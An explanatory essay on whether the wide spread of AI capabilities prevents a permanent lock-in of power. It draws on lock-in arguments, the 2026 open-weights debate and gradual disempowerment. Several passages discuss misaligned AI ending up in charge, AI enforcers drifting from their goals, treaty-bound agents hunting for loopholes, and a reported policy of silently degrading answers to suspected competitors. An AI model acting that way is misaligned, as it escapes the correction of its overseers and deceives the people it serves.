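# Does the wide spread of AI capabilities prevent permanent lock-in of power?

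## What lock-in means and how AI spreads

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the possibilities for some important feature of that future, such as who rules or by what values. Human extinction would be one example, and the rise of a government that nobody could ever remove would be another. Rulers who wanted to keep power permanently have so far failed because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, their soldiers changed sides or a foreign army invaded. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of failure, so that whoever holds power when it arrives might keep it for good.

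A common reply is that if many people, firms and states have AI, no one of them can use it to rule the rest. This spread of AI capability is called diffusion. Security writers often call it proliferation and usually consider it a danger. To judge the reply, we need to know what it would take to lock in the future and what exactly new holders receive when AI spreads.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

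Most later writers start from the definition of lock-in that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought. They call a feature of humanity's long-term future locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are roughly those that a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random.

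Their main concern is a special case, global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it. The three also count cases that end before civilisation does, provided that they last millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is. Neither definition requires a tyrant or a bad outcome, and someone might want to lock in basic human rights, for example.

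William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks this is the best definition available but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that the word suggests a state no one can leave, whereas in some of the cases that worry him most, a ruling group could change its mind and reshape society at any time but never does. Defining lock-in as a state that lasts doesn't work well either. Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the world's hegemon after the invention of superintelligent AI. Either regime might change a great deal over the following centuries, yet the long-run future could differ greatly depending on which country won. The definition he prefers also sets no threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable", so there is no sharp line between lock-in and path-dependence, the social scientists' term for the way past decisions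 constrain later ones.

MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how lock-in might come about, grants that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it gets the point across.

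Under any of these definitions, lock-in of power and lock-in of values can happen separately. A dictator might rule for a thousand years and change his views several times, or a creed might outlive a long series of governments. MacAskill cares mostly about values. Whether diffusion prevents lock-in is primarily a question about power, though a group that held power permanently would be well placed to lock in values too.

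### Why AI might make permanence possible

Finnveden and colleagues claim that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and their argument does not involve superintelligence. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions. One of their examples, a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, can illustrate each step of the argument.

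For the ban to last, its meaning must first be preserved. A written treaty would become hard to apply, because its drafters could not foresee every future weapon and nobody could ask them later what they had meant. With AGI, the drafters could leave behind an AI system that had discussed edge cases with them at length and could judge whether a new device falls under the ban. Engineers could protect the stored system from decay by keeping many copies of the data and always taking the majority reading, since the chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computation can be protected in the same way with tolerable overhead, because an error-corrected version of a calculation with *w* steps needs a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*. Keeping copies in many distant places would protect against fires and earthquakes, so only a worldwide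 catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Next, someone has to enforce the ban. Human inspectors take bribes, get tired and come to doubt the cause. AGI could do all of this work, but only if its designers could make it reliably pursue the goal they intended, which is the unsolved alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than AI developers face today. Its systems would need only human-level ability, and it could check them with slow and expensive methods because it could forbid less carefully controlled competitors. An imperfect copy of the goal might also be good enough, since the enforcers could decide some borderline cases differently from the founders as long as they stopped egregious violations and mostly left ordinary life alone.

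AI systems that keep learning may still drift slowly from their original goals. The proposed remedy is to store the original system. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts several fresh copies, which have had no time to drift, briefs them in different ways and lets them compare conclusions. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to question them directly. An institution that feared drift above everything could go further and halt research in philosophy, or all technological change.

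The last step is to prevent disruption from outside. Natural disasters are a smaller problem than other people, since even an asteroid that darkened the sky for years would not stop machines that run on nuclear power or stored energy. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They argue that it could keep that dominance by watching everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of comparable strength, or leaving to settle space on their own.

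They estimate the cost of this. In 2022, about $10 an hour rented eight graphics chips that together had, by their figures, roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, one full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the whole world produces. The extreme form of the surveillance argument therefore depends on computing getting much cheaper or the world much richer. They expect both, and cite past price falls of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years, the watchers would still cost more than $100 trillion a year at the low end of that range, and about $2 trillion at the high end. They also think that far less surveillance would probably be enough.

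They call the first and third steps solid. They are somewhat less certain of the second, because they cannot show that they have identified every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since one that accepted complete stagnation would meet few new situations. A failure of the second step would not be reassuring, because they expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in charge if alignment fails. But the third step is solid only for an institution that is already dominant. The argument does not show that any group would become dominant, and how much dominance a group would need is a separate question.

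MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" suggests that lock-in could have a modest starting point. If the leaders of a world government could secure their position for only ten years, they could use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. They would never need the technology for permanent rule, only enough to reach the next stage, so the point of no return might come long before anyone could build the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

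MacAskill puts no number on the risk at each stage, so the figures here are illustrative. If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, they would have about a 17% chance of lasting seventeen stages, which would cover 1.3 million years if the first stage lasted ten years and each one after it was twice as long as the last. If the risk also halved each time, the chance of never losing power would be about 81%. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that each stage lets the leaders secure a longer one. A regime that could only ever secure the next ten years, at the same 10% risk, would more likely than not lose power within seventy years. Outside rivals are an obvious reason the stages might not lengthen.

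The same process can serve better ends. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines a leading country that pauses AI development for a month, then realizes it needs more time and extends the pause as often as necessary.

Some years earlier, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky had identified competition between societies as the critical point. He thought technology could plausibly deal with most of the other things that kept past rulers from fixing their societies in place, including ageing and death, the turnover of generations, the limits of a government's reach and natural disasters. Competition seemed different to him, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad, and better technology helps the attacker too. He did not think this ruled out lock-in, since whoever developed the decisive AI first, even by a few months,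 might pull so far ahead that no competitor remained. Whether competitors remain depends in part on how AI spreads.

### What spreads when AI spreads

Current AI models are neural networks, large webs of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which a model works through billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. Both need compute, meaning specialised chips and the power to run them.

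The first and largest stage of training a leading AI system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Bengio and colleagues put the price of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. But the finished model is a file of weights that can be copied for almost nothing, so how far it spreads depends heavily on what its owner does with that file.

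Many developers keep their models' weights private and offer hosted access. The model runs on the host's servers, and customers reach it through a website or an interface for other software. The host can monitor, limit or end customers' use. Other developers release open weights, a file that anyone can download and, with the right hardware, run. Open-source release, strictly defined, also requires things such as the code, the training data and the freedom to use all of it for any purpose. People who download the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose, at far lower cost than the original training. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall open weights, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to trace.

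Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. It can work even when the teacher's weights are secret, because a hosted model sends its outputs to every customer. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. It can shorten the lag, the time by which a follower's best model trails the frontier.

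The spread of AI can mean the spread of models, cheap use, know-how or chips, and one can spread without the others. A government that has downloaded a model no longer needs the developer's cooperation to run it, but the model stays as capable as it was at release unless someone improves it.

Of the ways AI spreads, cheap use has reached the most people. Bengio and colleagues report at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most of these users rely on a hosted service and would lose access if the host stopped providing it.

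Know-how spreads more slowly because specialised staff hold it and developers guard much of it as a trade secret. Someone who distils a strong model gets much of its ability without learning how to build its successor.

Chips are physical objects that can't be downloaded. They matter more than they used to because newer "reasoning" models get better results by spending more compute on each answer. If two states had the same model weights but one had a thousand times as many chips, that state could get far more use out of the weights by running more copies and letting each work for longer. However, Bengio and colleagues note that distillation and methods for training across scattered machines are making many projects less dependent on huge central facilities.

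The distinctions matter because many people in a country could use a hosted assistant even if no one there could build one, or even run one if the host withdrew. They also explain why specialists who agree on the facts can disagree about release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping the weights of others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

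The wide spread of AI could prevent a permanent lock-in of power if open weights, cheap use and broad access preserved enough independent rivals to stop any group from entrenching itself. But it could also lead to consolidation by causing disorder, frightening states into centralizing control or provoking rivals to strike first.

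## The argument that many holders of AI prevent permanent rule

The idea that several holders of power can stop any one of them from ruling alone is much older than AI. In *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay in favour of ratifying the United States Constitution, James Madison argued that outside safeguards were too weak to keep the branches of government separate. He wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that the people who ran each branch should have both the means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so.

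Elon Musk applied similar reasoning to AI in 2015, when he and others founded OpenAI. He thought the best way to stop one person or a small group from using AI to overpower everyone else was to give it to as many people as possible. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that openness might make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he feared that it would also make the race between developers closer, until no developer could win if it took safety measures that slowed its work or reduced its AI's performance.

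People who make this argument usually state only part of it. Call an actor, or a bloc acting as one, a consolidator if it is trying to gain lasting control over everyone else. The full argument then needs six premises:

1. No consolidator can entrench itself for good without uncontested dominance. A believable way for rule to become permanent while several comparable powers still existed would refute this.
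2. Rivals with capable AI can deny a consolidator that dominance. This is false if a modest lead in AI can quickly grow into an overwhelming one.
3. Diffusion creates such rivals. It might not, if AI reached billions of people without giving any of them enough power to matter.
4. The rivals are independent, so that neither the consolidator nor one common failure could switch off their power to resist. Evidence that most of them rely on the same few models, hosts or chip suppliers would count against this.
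5. Nobody can withdraw their access to AI. One government or company cutting its rivals off from models, or from the compute to run them, would be a counterexample.
6. Diffusion does not itself bring on consolidation. This fails if widely held AI causes so much disorder or fear that people accept central control, or if it provokes a leading state to attack before others catch up.

James Madison did not think that just any collection of rivals would prevent oppression. He predicted that if Rhode Island left the union, its factions would take turns oppressing each other until they themselves called for a power independent of the people. He thought a large republic was safer because it contained so many different interests that a majority would rarely unite for an unjust purpose.

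### Does permanent rule require dominance?

The best support for the first premise comes from Finnveden and colleagues, because most of their reasons for expecting an institution to last depend on its uncontested military and economic dominance. Its wealth would let it build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone it had to watch, and its military strength would let it survive mistakes and correct them. It might also need to keep its AI the most advanced in the world, if necessary by banning anything better, because those watching a much more capable system might not understand what it was doing. A rival of similar strength would undermine all of this, because it would have its own loyal systems, nobody could forbid its research, and it could exploit any serious mistake.

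They are more tentative about how much control such an institution would need. They suggest that it would have to control military capabilities, people's ability to escape its reach, and possibly the spread of some ideas, but could otherwise leave people alone. It could even give some of its essential work to imperfectly aligned AI systems, under limited supervision or with several services doing the same job. Their main uncertainty is about cybersecurity. A highly centralised world might be open to hacks that would not cause worldwide problems in a decentralised one, so a small group of skilled hackers might threaten a government that no army could defeat.

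The counterweight argument's first premise is that lasting rule requires dominance, but they argue only that dominance, together with reliable AI, would be sufficient for it. They even think it plausible that stability would not require a single dominant institution. Their claim about permanence also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, so the founders could be the rivals who were supposed to prevent it. The premise is most convincing when one group wants to rule over others who are able to refuse. Whether a world with many powers could become locked in by some other route is a separate question.

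### How a rival could stop a consolidator

A rival can block permanent rule in roughly four ways. It can deter the consolidator by threatening unacceptable harm. It can escape the consolidator's reach or shelter others who do. It can expose what the consolidator is doing, or show the consolidator's subjects that people live better elsewhere. Or it can replace the consolidator, by defeating it or winning over its supporters, although the rival might then entrench itself.

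The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. Finnveden and colleagues cite his argument, but they think ideas would be much less dangerous to an institution whose essential supporters were AI systems with stable goals. Exposure to better societies should therefore be most effective against anyone consolidating power early on, while they still need human soldiers, officials and engineers.

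Not everyone with access to AI can do any of these things. An effective rival has to pass four tests:

- Capacity: it has enough power to block the consolidator in at least one of these ways.
- Independence: its power does not depend on anything that the consolidator, or one common failure, could switch off.
- Durability: it can keep resisting for as long as the threat lasts.
- Will: it wants to resist, and would rather bear the cost than submit or join in.

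Versions of all four appear in Madison. His means and motives correspond to capacity and will. He wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, and he thought judges would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them, because they held office permanently. He also saw that the branches could not all be equally able to defend themselves, so he proposed splitting the strongest, the legislature, into two houses. For AI, this suggests that dividing a leading actor might succeed where strengthening weak ones does not. But Madison's branches belonged to a single government that could enforce its laws, and rival states have no such government above them.

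How much capacity is enough depends on whether the leader is pulling away. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between their owners stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, a single breakthrough lets whoever finds it first make the next discoveries before anyone else can. In a simple model, each actor's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. A leader that starts twice as capable as its follower is then three times as capable by the time the leader's capability has doubled, and six times as capable by the time it has grown fivefold. Under those conditions, a rival could pass the capacity test one year and fail it the next without losing any capacity.

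The tests give different results for different holders of AI. A hobbyist who runs an open-weight model on a laptop does well on independence, because her model keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt or the internet goes down. The file will last too, although the model won't improve without further work and the police could take the laptop. Her main problem is capacity. She could help with exposure, for example by writing and translating reports for an opposition movement, but she can't deter an army. Most hobbyists also aren't trying to resist anyone.

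A bank has the money to hire people to run its own models, but many firms rent theirs. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-model company Reflection, reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises use through hosted interfaces in their working products. Open weights would free a bank from those providers, but it would still depend on a government for its licence and on courts to enforce its contracts. Its managers would also usually have more to gain by cooperating with whoever ruled. So the bank would probably lack both the independence and the will to resist, whichever model it used.

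A middle-sized state with an army but no leading AI laboratory looks more promising. It can tax, police its territory and defend its borders, and it can run a downloaded model across its whole government if it has the chips. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Independence is harder, because a state that bought its chips and weapons from the consolidator might get little use out of the model's weights after a quarrel. States tend to last, and they have a lot to lose from someone else's permanent rule. But a government might decide that joining the stronger side was safer than opposing it.

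A rival laboratory would be the best of the four at building AI, but its data centres stand on some state's territory, and it needs a steady supply of chips, electricity and investment. It could be a formidable rival to a foreign power, mainly in partnership with its own government. It would probably not be independent enough to resist that government, which could give it orders or seize its equipment. It may also lack the will to prevent permanent rule, since a laboratory that competes fiercely with the leader may only want to take the leader's place.

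Hundreds of millions of people use leading AI systems every week, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of effective rivals. Weak holders of AI can still work together. For example, a state might host a laboratory that had fled another country, and hobbyists might pass on what the laboratory found. Twenty weak rivals might also do a lot to prevent permanent rule even if they never cooperated.

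### The arithmetic of independent rivals

Suppose that 20 rivals each have a 10% chance of stopping a particular attempt at permanent rule. If their efforts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure, but the calculation shows why the number of rivals matters so much to the argument.

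The result depends heavily on the assumption that rivals fail independently. The proposal to preserve an institution's goals by storing many copies of them relies on the same kind of calculation. For that proposal, Finnveden and colleagues warn that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for large shocks, because a meteor that hits a computer affects every bit at once. Rivals could likewise fail together if a model they all used had a fault, or if a supplier stopped serving them all. The table changes one assumption at a time.

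| Assumption | Chance that at least one rival succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 independent rivals, 10% each | 88% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that one shared failure disables them all | 44% |
| 20 rivals in 3 groups that succeed or fail together, 10% per group | 27% |
| All 20 succeed or fail together, 10% | 10% |
| 20 independent rivals, 1% each | 18% |

The last row is especially relevant to open weights, because if wider access mostly adds rivals with a 1% chance each, it takes about 210 of them to match 20 rivals with a 10% chance each.

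The sum also assumes that one success is enough and that a rival's chance does not change as others join. Each rival might wait for someone else to take the risk, which would make the real figure lower. Rivals might instead form an alliance that could do what none of its members could do alone, which would make the real figure higher.

It also covers only one attempt. A consolidator that fails may try again, or another may take its place, and a single success is enough for permanent rule. If there were ten independent attempts, each with about an 88% chance of being blocked, the chance of blocking all ten would be about 27%.

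### A strong claim and a weak one

Even the favourable figure of 88% supports only the weak form of the counterweight argument, that diffusion makes lock-in less likely, and not the strong form, that diffusion prevents it.

The strong claim needs all six premises. Someone who gave each a 90% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have only 53% confidence that all six were true. The claim must also hold indefinitely, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that if there is some fixed chance each year that society enters a stable state, it will eventually enter one. If that chance were 0.1% a year, society would have a 37% chance of remaining open after a thousand years, and almost none after ten thousand. If diffusion cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, those figures would be 90% and 37%, so diffusion would greatly delay lock-in but not prevent it. For the strong claim to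 hold, the yearly risk would have to keep falling towards zero.

A delay could still be very valuable, because it might give people time to find a stable state that isn't a tyranny, such as one that makes some protections permanent and leaves most other things open. The weak claim also has wider support. The textbook page *What is an AI singleton?* lists decentralised development among the factors that make it less likely that one AI gains lasting power over everyone. According to the same page, wide access increases the risk of misuse by the public, while tight control increases the risk of misuse by those in charge.

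The weak claim therefore depends mainly on the sixth premise. The claim can hold even if some rivals are dependent and some lose access, because those who remain still reduce the odds of lock-in. But it fails if the spread of AI does more to bring on central control than the remaining rivals do to prevent it. Wide access would then raise the odds of lock-in, even if every new holder of AI opposed it.

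### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The argument reached a large audience in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 company signatories by 2 August, including the chipmaker Nvidia and, later, OpenAI.

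The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of cloud computing, chips and applications. They want customers to be able to run and adapt models themselves without depending on one provider. They warn that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", and they ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural". They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The fifth premise requires this loss of control, though it is a drawback if the model is dangerous.

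Most of this is an argument about markets. The signatories do not discuss permanent rule, and being able to change suppliers does not enable a company to resist a government. The frontier developers they describe are also mainly American, and a single government could give orders to all of them. Many of the signatories would also profit if customers ran their own models, since those customers would still have to buy chips or rent servers.

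Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of Mozilla, which signed the letter, argues for the fifth premise more directly in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He points out that a developer's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers, not from the model itself. Two million open models are already available on the download site Hugging Face, and many run on a laptop, so he concludes that there is no single kill switch. This is a good argument about models that people already have, but it does not show that they will be able to get the next ones or the chips to run them.

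A few weeks before the letter, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argued that safety researchers too readily assume that central control is the cautious choice. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a "permissioned frontier" that researchers can reach only by joining one of a few private companies. His example is a policy under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could silently degrade some answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. The episode is relevant to the fourth and fifth premises because it shows that a host can selectively weaken access for users who might become its rivals.

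Konwinski does not think openness alone would solve this. He puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and he wants public and philanthropic money to pay for a shared research centre with its own large supply of compute. He admits that even this centre would not match the budgets of the biggest laboratories. The cost of training also limits his comparison with the internet, whose designers chose to keep its protocols open. Anyone could afford to use those protocols, but a scientist who knows how to train a frontier model still needs billions of dollars to do it.

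Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, comes closest of these writers to the original worry about tyranny. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), he imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with AI's help. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions, a government can request them, and a spy can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, because hosted services generally require a card from a bank they trust. A model on her own computer avoids both problems. He reports that activists have already used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down.

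These examples are better evidence for independence and exposure than for capacity. Gladstein himself says that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists need. The regimes he has in mind still depend on human police and officials, whom protesters can persuade or embarrass.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He denied that the company had ever called for a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic sells hosted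 access to closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in the question.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. The most dangerous model, he wrote, might be one that its developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. His main objection is that this danger is the same whether or not other Chinese models have open weights, and whether or not American companies use them.

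This is a serious problem for the third premise. Diffusion spreads only the models that their owners release and what others can distil from hosted ones, and a consolidator would have strong reason to keep its best system to itself. Advocates of open weights can answer that good public models would still help other countries resist, and Amodei's reply does not rule this out. How much they would help depends on how far ahead the secret model was.

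Amodei proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would deliberately limit the spread of AI capabilities between states. He too relies on a rival to prevent permanent domination, but that rival is the United States, which is supposed to do this by staying ahead. Anthropic's reply leaves open what would restrain an American government or company that held such a lead.

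## Whether a world of many powers can still be locked in

Under the definition that Finnveden and colleagues use, a future can be locked in without one dominant ruler. In one of their examples, which has no ruler at all, many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, and from then on nobody can ever coordinate the whole of humanity. The counterweight argument depends on the assumption that lock-in needs a dominant ruler.

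### How a balance of power could freeze

MacAskill describes several routes to a permanent world of many powers. One is defence-dominance, where holding territory or a position is much easier than taking it, so a weak state can keep out a much stronger one. Past periods of defence-dominance ended when attackers found ways to overcome castles and trenches. For such a period to become permanent, defenders would have to keep their advantage until technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology. After that, no new weapon could end the defenders' advantage, and conquest would no longer change who governs whom.

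Defence could lock in a world of many powers only if it held against every new weapon, and against alliances as well as single attackers, which is a demanding condition. If, for illustration, each decade brought a 5% chance of a weapon that could defeat it, the defence would have about a 36% chance of lasting two centuries. MacAskill claims only that advanced technology could create such conditions, and he expects a rapid improvement in AI to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the others.

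He finds lasting defence-dominance more plausible once people settle space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first can keep it. If each system belonged to whoever reached it first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would hold almost everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a carefully designed procedure might still rest on a mistaken idea of fairness. Owners could later sell or give away their systems, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one.

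That moment might not be far off if AI speeds up technology as much as MacAskill expects. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If AI had spread widely by then, more groups would share in the first division of space, but that division would be just as permanent.

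States could also freeze their relations by agreement. MacAskill suggests that two countries could make a treaty binding indefinitely if all their police and military AIs obeyed it and each side could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm this. Both might want this, since war is expensive. Finnveden and colleagues see such AI systems as a possible solution to commitment problems, in which two sides would gain from a deal but neither trusts the other to keep it.

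*Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that follow their government's orders but refuse to do anything that would breach a chosen treaty. This could allow "nearly irrevocable commitments". For example, a leading state could promise to share the benefits of AI, and weaker states would no longer have to fear that it would break its word once it was far ahead. But an agent looking for loopholes on its government's behalf might conclude that the treaty does not bind it, because the agent never signed it and has no clear legal status. And if the treaty banned the use of AI to automate AI research, a breach on a state's internal networks might go unnoticed for a long time.

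The proposal also leaves open when a state may withdraw, which is the most important detail for lock-in. A treaty that its members can leave or renegotiate is a strong commitment but not a permanent one. Without such a clause, the machines would enforce the signatories' wishes on later governments, even if every government involved had come to regret the deal.

A government can also make its own regime permanent without controlling anyone else's. It could use AI to enforce a constitution at home, and MacAskill thinks the regime could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. He points out that such a government might not need to watch its citizens. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chose, and parents or rulers might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A population designed to love its leader would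 not rebel, and it would not want to join freer and richer societies even if rivals showed it what they were like.

### Many powers with the same values

If fifty independent governments survived but all came to hold similar values and were very unlikely to adopt others, the world would meet Finnveden and colleagues' definition of global value lock-in, even though no government had conquered another.

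They think that values might stabilise by default if technology has matured, people no longer die of old age, anyone can cheaply align AI with any goal, and AI systems are equally good at gaining money and power whatever their final goals are. Those conditions would preserve whatever mixture of values existed at the time, so something else would have to make the values similar. Social pressure could do this. MacAskill imagines people who can edit their own minds choosing to feel an unshakeable abhorrence of whatever their community condemns. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas become accepted mainly because the holders of the old ones die. If moral progress works in the same way, a free society could end that progress by designing every new generation to agree with the present one.

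Agreement need not be bad. Finnveden and colleagues accept that institutions that took philosophy seriously might reach similar conclusions from very different starting points, perhaps because some moral claims are true. They concede that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has deliberated for a long time and would still listen to objections. Counting independent powers doesn't distinguish them either.

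Competition can also make societies alike. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of agriculture, which let larger groups live close together and so favoured hierarchical societies. Egalitarian values probably became less common as a result, although no one planned it. If AI similarly favours one way of organising a society, competition might push every power towards it.

### Losing influence with nobody in charge

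Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI will favour societies that give people less and less say. They think economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human interests at present partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but more because these systems need people in order to work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

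If AI does the work, institutions stop depending on people. Households no longer earn wages, so companies have less reason to make what households want. Governments funded by oil already tend to be less accountable to their citizens than governments funded by taxes, and a government funded by AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also use AI to replace soldiers and police who might refuse its orders. An ideology that ruined its followers used to decline with them, but AI systems could keep it going.

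This can happen without anyone seizing power. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps people in every important post fears falling behind its rivals. Using one part of society to correct another may only move the problem. A state that taxed AI and paid everyone an income would support households, but citizens would lose the leverage they had when the state needed their taxes, and they would depend on its payments instead. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in a permanent, worldwide loss of human influence, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

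This is a problem for the counterweight argument, because the pressure comes from the same rivalry that is supposed to protect us. The pressure can also build up among companies inside a single country. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* lists treating the gradual disempowerment argument as merely another "multipolar scenario" among the ways people avoid its implications. But more states in the race would make it harder for any of them to slow down.

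The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of the mechanism but expects a small elite to keep its influence, though most people might well lose theirs. Even if people earned no wages, some would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. These owners would also decide which culture to pay for. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The author guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though engineers have solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes are explicitly rough, so this estimate is only a loose indication of the author's view.

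According to the same reply, the elite could protect itself by cooperating. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, a few dozen people run them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. This all depends on the leaders being few. In the author's attempt at the most convincing case for the other side, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several competing blocs of states and hundreds of firms adapting the models. In that scenario, companies gain by selling slightly misaligned AI, customers adopt beliefs that excuse it, and anyone who holds back owns a shrinking share of the economy. So the author, though sceptical, finds the opposing argument most persuasive in roughly the world that advocates of diffusion hope for.

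Much of the disagreement is about whether keeping control of an AI puts its owner at a competitive disadvantage. If she can tell an aligned AI to make as much money as possible and then hand it over, she can compete at full speed and keep the final say. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a civilisation can drift away from human interests while every AI system in it follows its instructions. People can also lose control of something they still own in name. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. However, English kings lost much of their power by force. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and an invasion drove out James II, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual decline.

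Partial lock-in, in which most people lose influence and a few keep it, therefore seems better supported than total lock-in. It would still seriously undermine the purpose of the counterweight argument, because twenty governments might keep each other in check while almost nobody living under them had any power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as passive. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. He also thinks Europe, China and the United States will probably follow different paths because their institutions differ so much, which makes a uniform and permanent loss of influence less likely. But he concedes that the direct impact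 of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to predict unrest and stop it early.

Divergence would help only if the societies that kept their people in charge could survive alongside those that didn't. If defence were easier than attack, they could survive even while somewhat slower and poorer than their neighbours, because nobody could conquer them, but this would protect cruel states just as well.

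### Twenty states that cannot conquer each other

Suppose technology has matured and the world has settled into twenty states of equal size. No state or alliance can conquer any other. Some are democracies, some are dictatorships, and a few are theocracies. Each has AI police loyal to its constitution.

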